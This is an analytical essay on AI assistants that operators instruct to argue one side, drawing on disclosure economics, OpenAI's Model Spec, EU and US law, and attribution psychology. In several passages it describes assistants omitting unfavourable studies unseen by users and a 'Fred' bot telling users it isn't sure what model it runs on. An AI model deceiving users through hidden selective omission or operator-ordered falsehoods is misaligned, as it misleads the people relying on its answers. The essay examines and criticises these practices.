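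He then considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. The assistant with a quota of three is in the same position as this salesman. The buyer knows what the salesman is doing and discounts the data accordingly, but however suspicious the buyer is, the rest of the evidence stays hidden.

Unravelling also fails if the seller might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He answers that investors can't be sure the manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

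Suppose buyers of a box of apples think there is a 50 percent chance that the seller never counted them, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who didn't count can't label their boxes, which hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who counted only a few apples can pass as sellers who didn't count by leaving off the label, which lowers the average for unlabelled boxes. The outcome is stable when sellers who counted 41 apples or fewer leave off the label and buyers value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples. A seller who knows that the box holds five apples can then sell it for the price of 41.

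Buyers aren't making a mistake, since 41 is the correct average, but someone who buys the box of five has still overpaid because the seller kept quiet.

### Adding an advocate for the other side

If one advocate leaves things out, the listener can also hear from an opponent with a motive to supply them, as in a courtroom. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce how much prior knowledge or shrewdness the listener needs.

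*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for using two opposed advocates, based on the effort of looking for evidence. Suppose a company might change its advice on alcohol in either direction, or leave it as it is. It hires one investigator to look for evidence on both sides, but can base the investigator's pay only on the final decision. If the investigator finds good evidence for each side, the two cancel out and the company leaves its advice alone, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing.

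The company therefore can't ensure a thorough search by paying one investigator. If it rewards the investigator when the advice stays the same, the investigator can collect the reward by doing nothing. If it rewards a change, an investigator who has found evidence for one side has a reason to stop there, or to hide any evidence for the other side. With two investigators, the company can pay each for winning, so both have a reason to keep looking.

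*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that pay for the information provided as well as for the decision, and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones. But these arguments are about motivating people. An AI assistant doesn't need a bonus to search both sides, so these arguments give an operator little reason to choose two one-sided assistants over a balanced one. An opposing assistant could still supply the evidence that the first one omits.

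Even that depends on the selection rules. In the example with ten studies, suppose a second assistant shows three unsupportive studies whenever at least three exist. Both assistants can show three studies as long as the number of supporting studies is between three and seven. The probability of that is 0.616 whether the claim is true or false, so a listener who hears three studies from each side is back at 50 percent. If three studies support the claim and seven don't, she is still at 50 percent after hearing both assistants, whereas reading all ten studies would bring her to 3 percent. She would also reach 3 percent if the second assistant could tell her that it had seven studies.

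An opponent can also accuse the first advocate of hiding something. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which each party chooses what to disclose and a cross-examiner tries to show that the other side withheld relevant information. They find that cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

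The listeners discussed so far have all been good at reasoning about probability. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested real people in a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and could disclose it or stay silent. The other then had to act, knowing the information only if it had been disclosed. If unravelling worked, the second player would treat silence as the worst possible news, and the first would gain nothing by staying silent.

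Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Judging by their actions and reported beliefs, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who withheld more were acting on their predictions.

The dependence on feedback is a problem for the website visitor. A player in a repeated game can learn what an advocate usually leaves out, but someone who drinks a glass of wine with dinner for a year doesn't find out whether it helped her heart.

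In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, researchers let senders disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders then revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two. The receivers didn't become more suspicious. Like these receivers, a listener who hears an assistant discuss heart attacks at length might not wonder why it never mentions blood pressure.

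A one-sided assistant is rarely silent, though. It usually has favourable evidence to show, and the listener has to discount it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

In their game, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. As make up 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent in a yellow one. The sender sees the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and may show some of them to the receiver but can't fake any. The receiver then estimates how likely the urn is to be red. The receiver earns more for a more accurate estimate, while the sender earns more for a higher one, whatever the urn's true colour.

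When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent on average, which is correct, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. When the sender could choose one ball out of fifty, their average estimate after seeing an A was only 64 percent. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had, and they understood that an A chosen from fifty was weaker evidence of a red urn.

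Receivers still didn't discount an A enough. Fifty balls from either urn almost always include an A, so if every sender showed their best ball, an A would carry almost no information and the estimate should stay close to 50 percent. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, avoided showing the best balls when the urn was yellow, so an A did carry some information. But even allowing for how senders behaved, receivers' estimates averaged 10 points too high with fifty balls, compared with about 7 points with one ball.

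When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' estimates was 0.59 if the senders had only three to choose from and 0.15 if they had fifty. Receivers got feedback after every round, and the results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, after they had had time to learn. These conditions favoured a suspicious listener, but receivers still corrected only partly for selection. The urn task is very different from questions about wine or health, where people bring their own opinions and knowledge. Experiments with a single AI adviser test listeners in a more realistic setting.

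A one-sided assistant might be harder to discount than the students were. Instructing it to make the strongest case and leave out the other side means telling it to act like the students who always showed their best balls, without the scruples that a minority of the students had.

### A very large stock of arguments

A large language model can draw on far more than ten studies, and when it has no study to cite, it can usually produce an argument. The ten-studies calculation shows what happens as the number of available studies grows. In each case here, the listener knows how many studies are available and that the assistant shows three supporting ones whenever it can.

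| Number of studies that exist | Probability of the claim after three supporting citations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 50 | 50% |

With fifty studies to choose from, the assistant can almost certainly find three that support a false claim, so the listener learns nothing from seeing three supporting studies. Farina and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of items the sender can show stays fixed while the number available grows, the amount a receiver can learn eventually falls to zero.

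If the visitor knows that the assistant argues one side and that there is plenty of research to choose from, she can conclude that three favourable studies should barely change her view. She doesn't need to know exactly how many studies there are on alcohol and the heart, or exactly how the association worded its instruction.

An advocate's evidence is harder to judge on an obscure question. If only four studies exist, three that support the advocate's side are strong evidence, and a listener would be wrong to dismiss them as cherry-picked. But a chatbot can write as fluently about an obscure topic as about a well-studied one, so a user who doesn't know the field may not be able to tell whether its case rests on most of the evidence or a small part of it.

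Bull and Watson (2018) find in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* that hard evidence may mislead a court if the litigant's private information is strong enough compared with what the evidence appears to show at face value. An assistant that has access to a whole literature but cites one study seems to create a similar imbalance.

The other assumptions behind unravelling don't fit chatbots well either. A user can in principle look up a cited study, but much of an assistant's case consists of interpretation and emphasis, which, like the claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", are harder to check than the weight of a diamond. Silence is also ambiguous, as it was with Dye's managers. An assistant that doesn't mention any genetic studies might have left them out on purpose or failed to retrieve them.

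Grossman's seller labels the box because suspicious buyers would otherwise pay nothing. An assistant with a standing instruction to omit the other side, however, may keep omitting it no matter how suspicious the user becomes. The operator could change the instruction if suspicious visitors stopped trusting the website, but the laboratory results suggest that many visitors wouldn't be suspicious enough to force the change.

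Users can learn more from an advocate by choosing the question themselves. Asking for more evidence helps when few studies exist. If the listener in the ten-studies case asks for six supporting studies and the assistant can produce them, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 95 percent. When hundreds of studies exist, asking for six is no better than asking for three.

It is more useful to ask about a particular kind of evidence, such as what the genetic studies found. Farina and colleagues discuss a similar policy for recruiters, who could require candidates to report specific parts of their work experience instead of letting them choose what to emphasize. They warn that reducing the sender's choice can make communication less informative, because weak evidence is very revealing when the sender has picked it as the best of a large stock.

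Their urn example shows why. If a sender has only one ball and it is a B, the urn has a 56 percent chance of being red. If the sender has fifty balls, always shows the best one, and shows a B, the urn is almost certainly yellow, because fifty balls from the red urn would have included an A. Similarly, if a user asks a well-informed assistant for its strongest evidence that moderate drinking protects the heart and gets only observational studies, the user has reason to suspect that better kinds of study don't support the claim. This inference holds only if the assistant offers its best evidence and doesn't invent any.

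Operators can help by stating how the assistant chooses its evidence as well as which side it argues. The association's notice could say that the assistant picks favourable studies from a large literature and doesn't mention the others. A workplace devil's advocate could go further, because its purpose is to help the team decide. The employer could instruct it to argue from every supporting study it finds and to say how many studies it looked at. The team would still hear the case against its draft, and would also know if three out of ten studies supported that case.

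## What written rules allow operators to configure

An employer that builds its devil's advocate on an OpenAI model can tell it either to report how many studies it looked at or to cite three favourable studies and leave out the rest. OpenAI's published rules leave this choice mostly to the operator. Public law requires some disclosure, but it rarely requires telling users which side the assistant was assigned to argue.

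OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 update that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The newest version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values is honesty and transparency, and that developers direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

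The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He was comparing the documents as wholes, so OpenAI may have changed individual examples. The examples most relevant to one-sided assistants appear in the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI restated the main rules behind them in March 2026.

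### Objectivity as a default

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI gives every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Operators and users can't override root or system rules. The default of objectivity has "user" authority, so a user can switch it off with an explicit instruction. An operator can too, because an operator's instructions outrank a user's.

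By default, the model answers factual questions from reliable evidence and gives competing positions attention in proportion to their acceptance and support. If three out of ten studies favoured moderate drinking, it should make clear that most didn't. An operator can remove this safeguard with a one-sentence instruction.

Under a separate user-level rule, the model should fulfil most requests to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's examples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys and a case for Stalin as a good leader. The sample reply about Stalin begins with the fact that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. In both examples the user asks for the argument, so the request makes clear that the reply will argue one side.

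OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis or omission. An assistant would break this rule if it left out the genetic studies on its own initiative, but not if it did so on the wine association's orders, although the visitor might read the same reply.

The rules on politics are stricter. OpenAI's root-level rules ban content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allow a persuasive speech for a general audience. Its usage policies, a separate set of rules for customers, also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. A campaign that put a one-sided assistant on its website could break OpenAI's terms even if the model behaved as the Spec intends. The wine association could also break them by using its assistant to lobby.

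### An operator who opposes affirmative action

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer "from the point of view of someone opposing affirmative action". The user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The approved reply begins with "No" and argues that the policy tries to stop racial discrimination by discriminating on the basis of race. OpenAI marks the model's usual answer, that it has no opinion but can present several perspectives, as a violation.

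OpenAI then concedes that the user may not know about the override. It generally gives developers "broad latitude" to customize the model this way, but warns that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies and could lead to action against the developer's account.

The permission rests on the developer's latitude rather than the user's understanding, because OpenAI grants it even when the user has none. OpenAI defends that latitude elsewhere by trusting that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market". This is plausible for restrictions that users notice, since someone whose recipe app won't discuss sport can open another app. But a visitor to the wine producers' website who never hears of the genetic studies won't notice the omission, and so has no reason to leave over it.

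A better argument for the rule is that the model often can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer, let alone what that person has read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The debate app and the wine website could send the model the same instruction. If the model responded to every such instruction with a warning, it would interrupt the student's practice round to tell the student about something they had just set up.

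According to this argument, the operator should tell users about the assigned side, and OpenAI should enforce that through its usage policies. The warning attached to the example is too vague, because an operator who reads that "some forms" of deception are against the rules still doesn't know whether it has to disclose the instruction.

The model could also signal an assigned viewpoint while still arguing for it. OpenAI requires something like this in a more trivial case, where a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved reply, the model explains that it can't answer in miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. OpenAI says that giving only the kilometres would mislead the user by not mentioning the conflict.

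Yet the person asking about affirmative action can't see that anything has changed, unlike someone who asked for miles and got an answer in kilometres. OpenAI's general rule forbids the model from quietly applying an instruction that materially changes its answer if this would mislead the user, unless the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential. The developer in the affirmative-action example hasn't marked it that way, so it is hard to see how a bare "No" complies, unless OpenAI thinks that people who ask a chatbot what it believes don't expect the answer to be its own.

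If the user doesn't know about the instruction, the assistant also fails the first condition for advocacy without deception, which is that the user knows someone assigned the side. And the assistant has answered in character when the user sincerely asked for its view. Opening with a phrase such as "Speaking as an opponent of affirmative action" would fix both problems, with little downside for most developers.

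### From a value question to a factual one

Hidden advocacy is harder to defend on a factual question, such as whether moderate drinking protects the heart, than on a moral one, such as affirmative action. People who ask about affirmative action usually know that others disagree, and they can judge an argument about fairness for themselves, but users can't judge a study that nobody mentions. OpenAI's rules nevertheless apply the same user-level default to both kinds of question.

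In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI applies the idea directly to facts. It describes truthfulness and objectivity as "anchors for trust", which only explicit instructions can override. It adds that if a user wants a different "factual stance", an explicit instruction keeps the shift "transparent and legible". That is true for a user who writes the instruction, but if the wine association writes it, the shift is transparent to the association and not necessarily to the user.

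The rule against lying limits what the association can have the assistant say. OpenAI defines lying to include both intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. This rule also has user authority, so explicit instructions can override it but implied ones can't. An instruction to make the case for moderate drinking and leave the other side to others explicitly covers the omission. It doesn't tell the assistant to invent a trial of nurses or claim that genetic studies confirmed the benefit, so the ban on false statements should still apply. That ban should also cover "on balance, the research favours a daily glass" if the assistant hasn't weighed the evidence on both sides.

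The visitor with high blood pressure has some further protection, because OpenAI's models should by default give medical information without definitive advice and recommend professional help where appropriate. A developer can override this default too, but only explicitly, and an instruction to argue for moderate drinking doesn't do that. A model that followed the Spec closely would make the case for wine and still suggest that the visitor see a doctor.

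An operator can even instruct the model to say something false. OpenAI gives the example of Fred, a bot whose developer wants to hide from users that it is built on the model GPT-4. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves the reply that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI says the model should comply with developers "without trying to police the truth", though using its output to mislead people may violate the usage policies. If an operator ordered false claims about alcohol, the model might refuse under higher-level rules against causing harm, but not under the rule against lying.

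In a second example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies them. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". Grotius would have agreed, since this user asked for the untruths. But Fred's user does expect the truth, and OpenAI excuses Fred's answer because of who gave the order.

OpenAI's rules permit an assistant to argue one side to both the debate student and the website visitor. The student is in much the same position as the satirist, at least regarding one-sidedness, while the visitor is closer to Fred's user.

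### Asking the assistant about its instructions

OpenAI tells its models to keep the text of an operator's instructions private by default. If the visitor asks the wine assistant, "Were you told to argue for one side?", how it should answer depends partly on whether the association marked the instruction as confidential.

If the operator didn't ask for secrecy, the assistant must not lie to protect the instruction. In a similar example, a developer bans the word "delve" without asking for secrecy, and the model tells a user that it can't say that word. The wine assistant could likewise admit that it argues only one side, though OpenAI's preference for keeping instructions private might lead it not to say.

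If the association marked the instruction as confidential, the assistant should refuse to answer. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. It expects the lies to be necessary only when someone is trying to extract a secret, for example by guessing it one word at a time and watching for a refusal. An ordinary visitor should therefore get a refusal rather than a denial. But an operator can still keep her from getting an answer by adding one line to the instructions.

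### The stricter line for ChatGPT

OpenAI accepts tighter limits on ChatGPT, its own consumer product. It says it will never use system messages, its own instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity there. Where users expect objectivity, "particularly" in ChatGPT, OpenAI also tells the model not to let outsiders' customization introduce biases or omissions that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

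With that second commitment, OpenAI does make the permission depend on what users expect. This matters for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people configure. Users presumably don't expect balance from one called "Devil's Advocate", but they do from "Heart Health Guide", so a hidden instruction there to favour wine would seem to break the rule.

OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers to follow its ChatGPT commitments in their own products, because the commitments "may not make sense in all cases". It adds that users can always get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products, but that doesn't help a website visitor who doesn't know she needs one.

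xAI's instruction that Grok should not rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI can keep the company's own opinions out of its chatbot, but it doesn't deal with an outside operator who assigns a side.

### What the law requires operators to tell users

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires identity disclosure: telling users that they are talking to an AI. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts its own name on it. The provider must design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Users must get the information clearly, by the time of their first interaction at the latest. (Some laws elsewhere require chatbots to repeat such a notice at intervals.)

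The wine producers' page has a label stating that an AI writes the answers, so it probably complies with Article 50(1), which doesn't require the association to say that the AI argues only one side. A neutral health assistant can carry the same label as a wine advocate. Researchers have tested how this kind of label affects an assistant's influence.

Other EU law could still stop the association. Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006 bans health claims in commercial communications for drinks with more than 1.2 percent alcohol, and the ban would probably cover an assistant that promotes wine as good for the heart. Telling users that the assistant argues an assigned side wouldn't help, because the ban applies to the claim itself.

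Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to requiring intent disclosure, which means telling users that the AI's job is to persuade them and of what. Under the regulation, a political advertisement must state that it is one, name its sponsor and, where relevant, identify the election, referendum or legislative process it concerns. It must also include or link to a notice with further details, such as how much the sponsor paid. A reader can usually work out from this which side the advertisement is on and who is behind it.

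The broad definition of political advertising covers messages by or for a political actor, except purely private or commercial ones, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A party's campaign assistant could fall under it, although the regulation was written mainly for advertisements, not for conversations that differ for every reader. The wine association's assistant might qualify if its purpose were to defeat a bill on warning labels, but not if the association only wanted to sell more wine. Even a full political label would identify who paid for the argument without revealing the selection rule, so a voter still wouldn't know whether the argument drew on three studies or fifty.

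The United States has a narrower rule for AI that federal agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

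Unlike OpenAI's affirmative-action example, this exception depends on what the user asked for or can easily see. A federal employee who asked for the case against affirmative action would have prompted the judgment, but if a vendor hid the same viewpoint in the system prompt, the employee would have neither asked for it nor had an easy way to see it. However, the order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or other documents, and documents given to a procurement officer may not reach the employee who reads the answer.

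The exception also applies only to the neutrality principle. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users seek factual information or analysis, and it has no such exception for a slant that users can see. An employee who asks a debating tool for the best case for moderate drinking arguably isn't seeking factual information in that sense, but one who asks whether to cut down on alcohol is. The order therefore treats values and facts differently, while OpenAI puts them under one default. The order sets conditions for government purchases, so it doesn't apply to the wine website.

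### Compliant models and informed users

These texts set out what operators may do and what they must disclose, but they aren't evidence that models follow the rules. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. With help from models, they wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec, and they had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the tests by importance or by how often such situations arise.

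Outsiders have raised similar doubts. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise in their specifications and what their models do. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that evaluations can miss real use, including extremely long chats. Guo and Wolfe say they still want to add longer conversations, among other things.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show what users understand, though. In the affirmative-action example, a model passes if it answers "No" in character, even though the user may not know that a developer chose the answer. Similarly, a lawyer could confirm from Article 50(1) that the wine association's label is adequate, but someone would have to ask visitors who see the label to find out whether they realise that the assistant is leaving things out.

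## How people treat a speaker they know was assigned a side

Visitors to the wine producers' website could fully understand a notice about the assistant's instructions and still think the assistant meant what it wrote. Psychologists have studied this problem with human speakers since the 1960s. They tell people that someone else chose a speaker's side, then ask what the speaker really thinks.

### Essays about Castro

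Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, ran three such experiments with students at Duke University. In the first, 51 students read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they thought another student had written in a political science exam. The exam question, printed with the essay, asked the writer to defend Castro, criticise him, or choose between the two.

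Participants then predicted how strongly the writer would agree with ten statements about Cuba, which gave a score from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). When the writer had chosen the side, the average was 59.6 for the pro-Castro writer and 17.4 for the anti-Castro writer. When the question had specified the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Those last two averages were 21 points apart, though they should have been close, because an assigned essay shows little except that the writer followed instructions.

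This is correspondence bias, the tendency to read a person's behaviour as showing their real attitude even when the situation dictated it.

Jones and Harris wondered whether some participants had missed the instruction or doubted the story about the exam. In the second experiment, 97 students read what they took to be the opening statement for a college debate, where people often argue for things they don't believe. Either the debater had chosen the side or the team's adviser had assigned it. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech understood that the debater had little choice, rating the debater's freedom at 2.08 on average on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, but they still tended to think that the debater favoured Castro.

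Some participants first had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves. This should have reminded them how little such a speech reveals about the writer's own views, but it made no systematic difference to their ratings.

In the third experiment, 121 students heard a recording of a student from Georgia or New Jersey speaking for or against racial segregation. On the tape, an experimenter gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, so listeners had less reason to think the speaker had come up with them. The table shows how far apart participants placed speakers on opposite sides. The third experiment used a longer scale, so its gaps aren't directly comparable with those from the other experiments.

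| Experiment | Gap when the speaker chose the side | Gap when someone else assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam essay on Castro | 42 | 21 |
| Debate speech on Castro | 35 | 18 |
| Segregation, speaker from New Jersey | 52 | 30 |
| Segregation, speaker from Georgia | 52 | 25 |

On average, knowing about the assignment roughly halved the gap each time, but people varied a lot. In the first experiment, ratings of the assigned pro-Castro writer had a variance of 148, while the next highest variance was 18. Jones and Harris suggest that some participants judged the writer by the essay and others ignored it almost entirely because it was assigned. A notice on a website might similarly work well for some visitors and hardly at all for others.

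The second experiment also included debaters who gave a balanced speech whatever their instructions. Giving a balanced speech when told to attack Castro is some evidence of sympathy for him. Participants rated debaters who did this at about 40, no higher than debaters who had simply obeyed an instruction to defend him. They put too much weight on obedience as evidence of a debater's views and too little on departing from instructions.

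### Replications and the missing "I can't tell"

In *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, Nalipay (2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 students in the Philippines, using essays about a new law on reproductive health. On the same 10-to-70 scale, the students' ratings of the writers' views differed by 21 points between the two sides, both when the side was assigned and when the writer had chosen it. The assignment made no significant difference, although the students' answers indicated that they had understood the writer's instructions.

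The gap for assigned essays in the Philippines was almost exactly the same as in the first Duke experiment, but the gap for freely chosen essays was only half as large. The topics and statements were different, so the match for assigned essays may be a coincidence. Still, the Philippine study is weaker evidence that people ignore an assignment than it first appears, because its participants were also cautious about the writers who had chosen freely.

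Many Labs 2, a large project published in 2018 that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, also tested the effect. It repeated a later study that compared cultures, not the Duke experiments. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication as successful, with participants inferring the writer's attitude partly from the essay. Research that Nalipay reviews suggests that the bias is stronger in individualist cultures such as the United States than in Japan or Korea, but exists there too.

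The basic finding is therefore solid, but critics have questioned what it means. The sensible answer to what the writer of an assigned essay thinks is "I can't tell," but the rating scales didn't include that option, and choosing the midpoint meant that the writer was neutral. The psychologist David Funder added in 1987 that an experimenter who hands over an essay implies that it is useful for the task. In 1984, Arthur Miller and colleagues had found that about 70 percent of participants in the assigned condition called the information they got unhelpful, yet the ratings still followed the essays.

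In *기본적 귀인오류와 대응편향의 검증에서 태도귀인 패러다임의 방법론적 오류로 인한 문제점*, Kim and Park (김 and 박, 2018) tested this criticism on American students. The students read essays arguing for or against the idea that talking face to face is better than phoning or emailing. Before rating the writer's attitude, they said whether they could judge it correctly. When the writer had chosen the side, 6 percent said they couldn't, compared with 44 percent when the writer had been assigned it.

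Even when writers were assigned a side, ratings of the writer's attitude differed by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale between essays on opposite sides, about a third of the difference for freely chosen essays. Participants who said they could judge the writer's attitude rated it in line with the essay. Those who said they couldn't had to rate it anyway, and the side the essay took had no significant effect on their ratings.

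김 and 박 take this as partial support for the criticism. The result could also count against the criticism, because the people who knew they were guessing didn't show the bias. Perhaps asking them first made it acceptable not to know, and they then stopped treating the essay as a clue to the writer's opinion. The result is fragile either way, because only 25 people said they couldn't judge and the comparison pooled assigned and chosen essays, so most of those who said they could judge had read an essay by someone who chose their side freely.

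The researchers had also dropped 24 of their original 122 participants, about a fifth, because they failed a check at the end that asked what the essay was about and whether its writer had been free to choose a side. They failed it even though they had just read the text. Excluding them is normal practice in an experiment about people who know the set-up, but an operator can't exclude the users who missed the notice.

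Despite these criticisms, many people still seem to treat an assigned argument as some evidence of what the speaker believes, though often without much confidence. In a second experiment by the same researchers, participants were generally least confident in judging the writer's attitude when the writer had followed instructions. The experiments may exaggerate how often people form an opinion about what an assistant believes, because nobody asks website visitors to rate it. On the other hand, a visitor who would answer "I can't tell" if asked may never consider the question on her own.

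### Why people don't discount enough

Jones and Harris point out that a debater could refuse the assignment, and that even one who accepts it chooses which arguments to use and how to word them. A good case for Castro may suggest that the writer has thought about the subject for a while. Jones and Harris would have expected no gap if the speakers had only read out someone else's text. A model instructed by an operator to argue for moderate drinking also chooses its arguments and wording, so its messages could give a similar impression of conviction.

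Another explanation is that people infer a speaker's character or attitude almost automatically and correct for the situation afterwards, if they make the effort. In a 1983 experiment by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, participants read sentences such as one in which Ted broke an expensive camera he had borrowed. They took 2.48 seconds on average to judge whether a word like "careless" described the person, which wasn't significantly longer than they took to judge the person's sex. They took 3.80 seconds to decide whether something about the situation had caused the event. Someone skimming an assistant's reply might make the quick inference without correcting for the situation.

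Participants at Duke knew the side was assigned, and many still inferred too much about the speaker's own views from the speech. This complicates the condition that a listener must know about the assignment. It doesn't make the debater a liar, and an operator with a clear notice isn't necessarily deceiving the visitors who read it. But an operator who knows that people make this mistake can at least avoid encouraging it, for example by stopping the assistant from writing "I believe" or "in my view".

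### Devil's advocates in groups

Colleagues may also make the opposite mistake and not take a devil's advocate's staged disagreement seriously enough. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published work comparing people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people who only played devil's advocate. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) summarise this research in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, writing that dissent is most powerful when it comes from people who believe it and that role-playing has trouble reproducing that effect.

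*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* mentions one possible reason, which is that role-players' counterarguments can be superficial. A language model could solve that problem, since it can write a forceful argument for almost anything. But listeners may also discount an argument because they know the speaker was told to make it, and better writing won't necessarily change that. Chiang and colleagues hoped that an instructed model would present "genuine opposing viewpoints". They may be right about the quality of the arguments, but a viewpoint adopted on instruction isn't genuine in the sense that mattered in Nemeth's comparison.

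Their own study was an early test using GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models. Groups of people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using recommendations from a second AI that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. The second AI was right 66 percent of the time overall but only 48 percent for Black defendants with few previous offences. The devil's advocate argued against either the second AI's recommendation or the group's majority, and either asked questions at the start or joined in throughout.

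When the devil's advocate argued against the recommendations throughout the discussion, groups relied on them more appropriately. The improvement was mainly in the kinds of case the recommending system was trained on. Groups did not use the recommendations significantly better or worse when the devil's advocate challenged the group's majority, which is the job the employer gave the tool in the alcohol team's chat. The groups that performed best also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so an employer who surveyed staff about such a tool might conclude that it was making things worse.

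### A colleague's opinion under the AI's name

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment by Soohwan Lee and colleagues with 96 people in 24 groups of four. Three members of each group played senior employees and one played a junior. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, such as an established contractor, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior believed that part of the pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

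Each group made one decision without AI and another with an AI agent that posted a message after every eight turns. Everyone could see in the chat that these messages came from an AI. In half the groups, the agent wrote its own counterarguments. In the others, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion, mixed in with its own counterarguments. Only the junior knew about this.

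| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the agent made only its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but didn't feel significantly safer. When it also relayed their views, juniors' ratings were worse on all three measures. Across the experiment, groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the agent, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

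In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already reported higher satisfaction with AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. The juniors' safety scores with the AI have the same average and spread in both papers, so the groups are probably the same, and the result shouldn't count as a replication.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed having an AI agent relay people's views, in the hope that they could disagree with their superiors without exposing themselves. But some seniors paid little attention to the agent. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one explained. Juniors whose own views had gone into the agent's messages then watched the group ignore those views.

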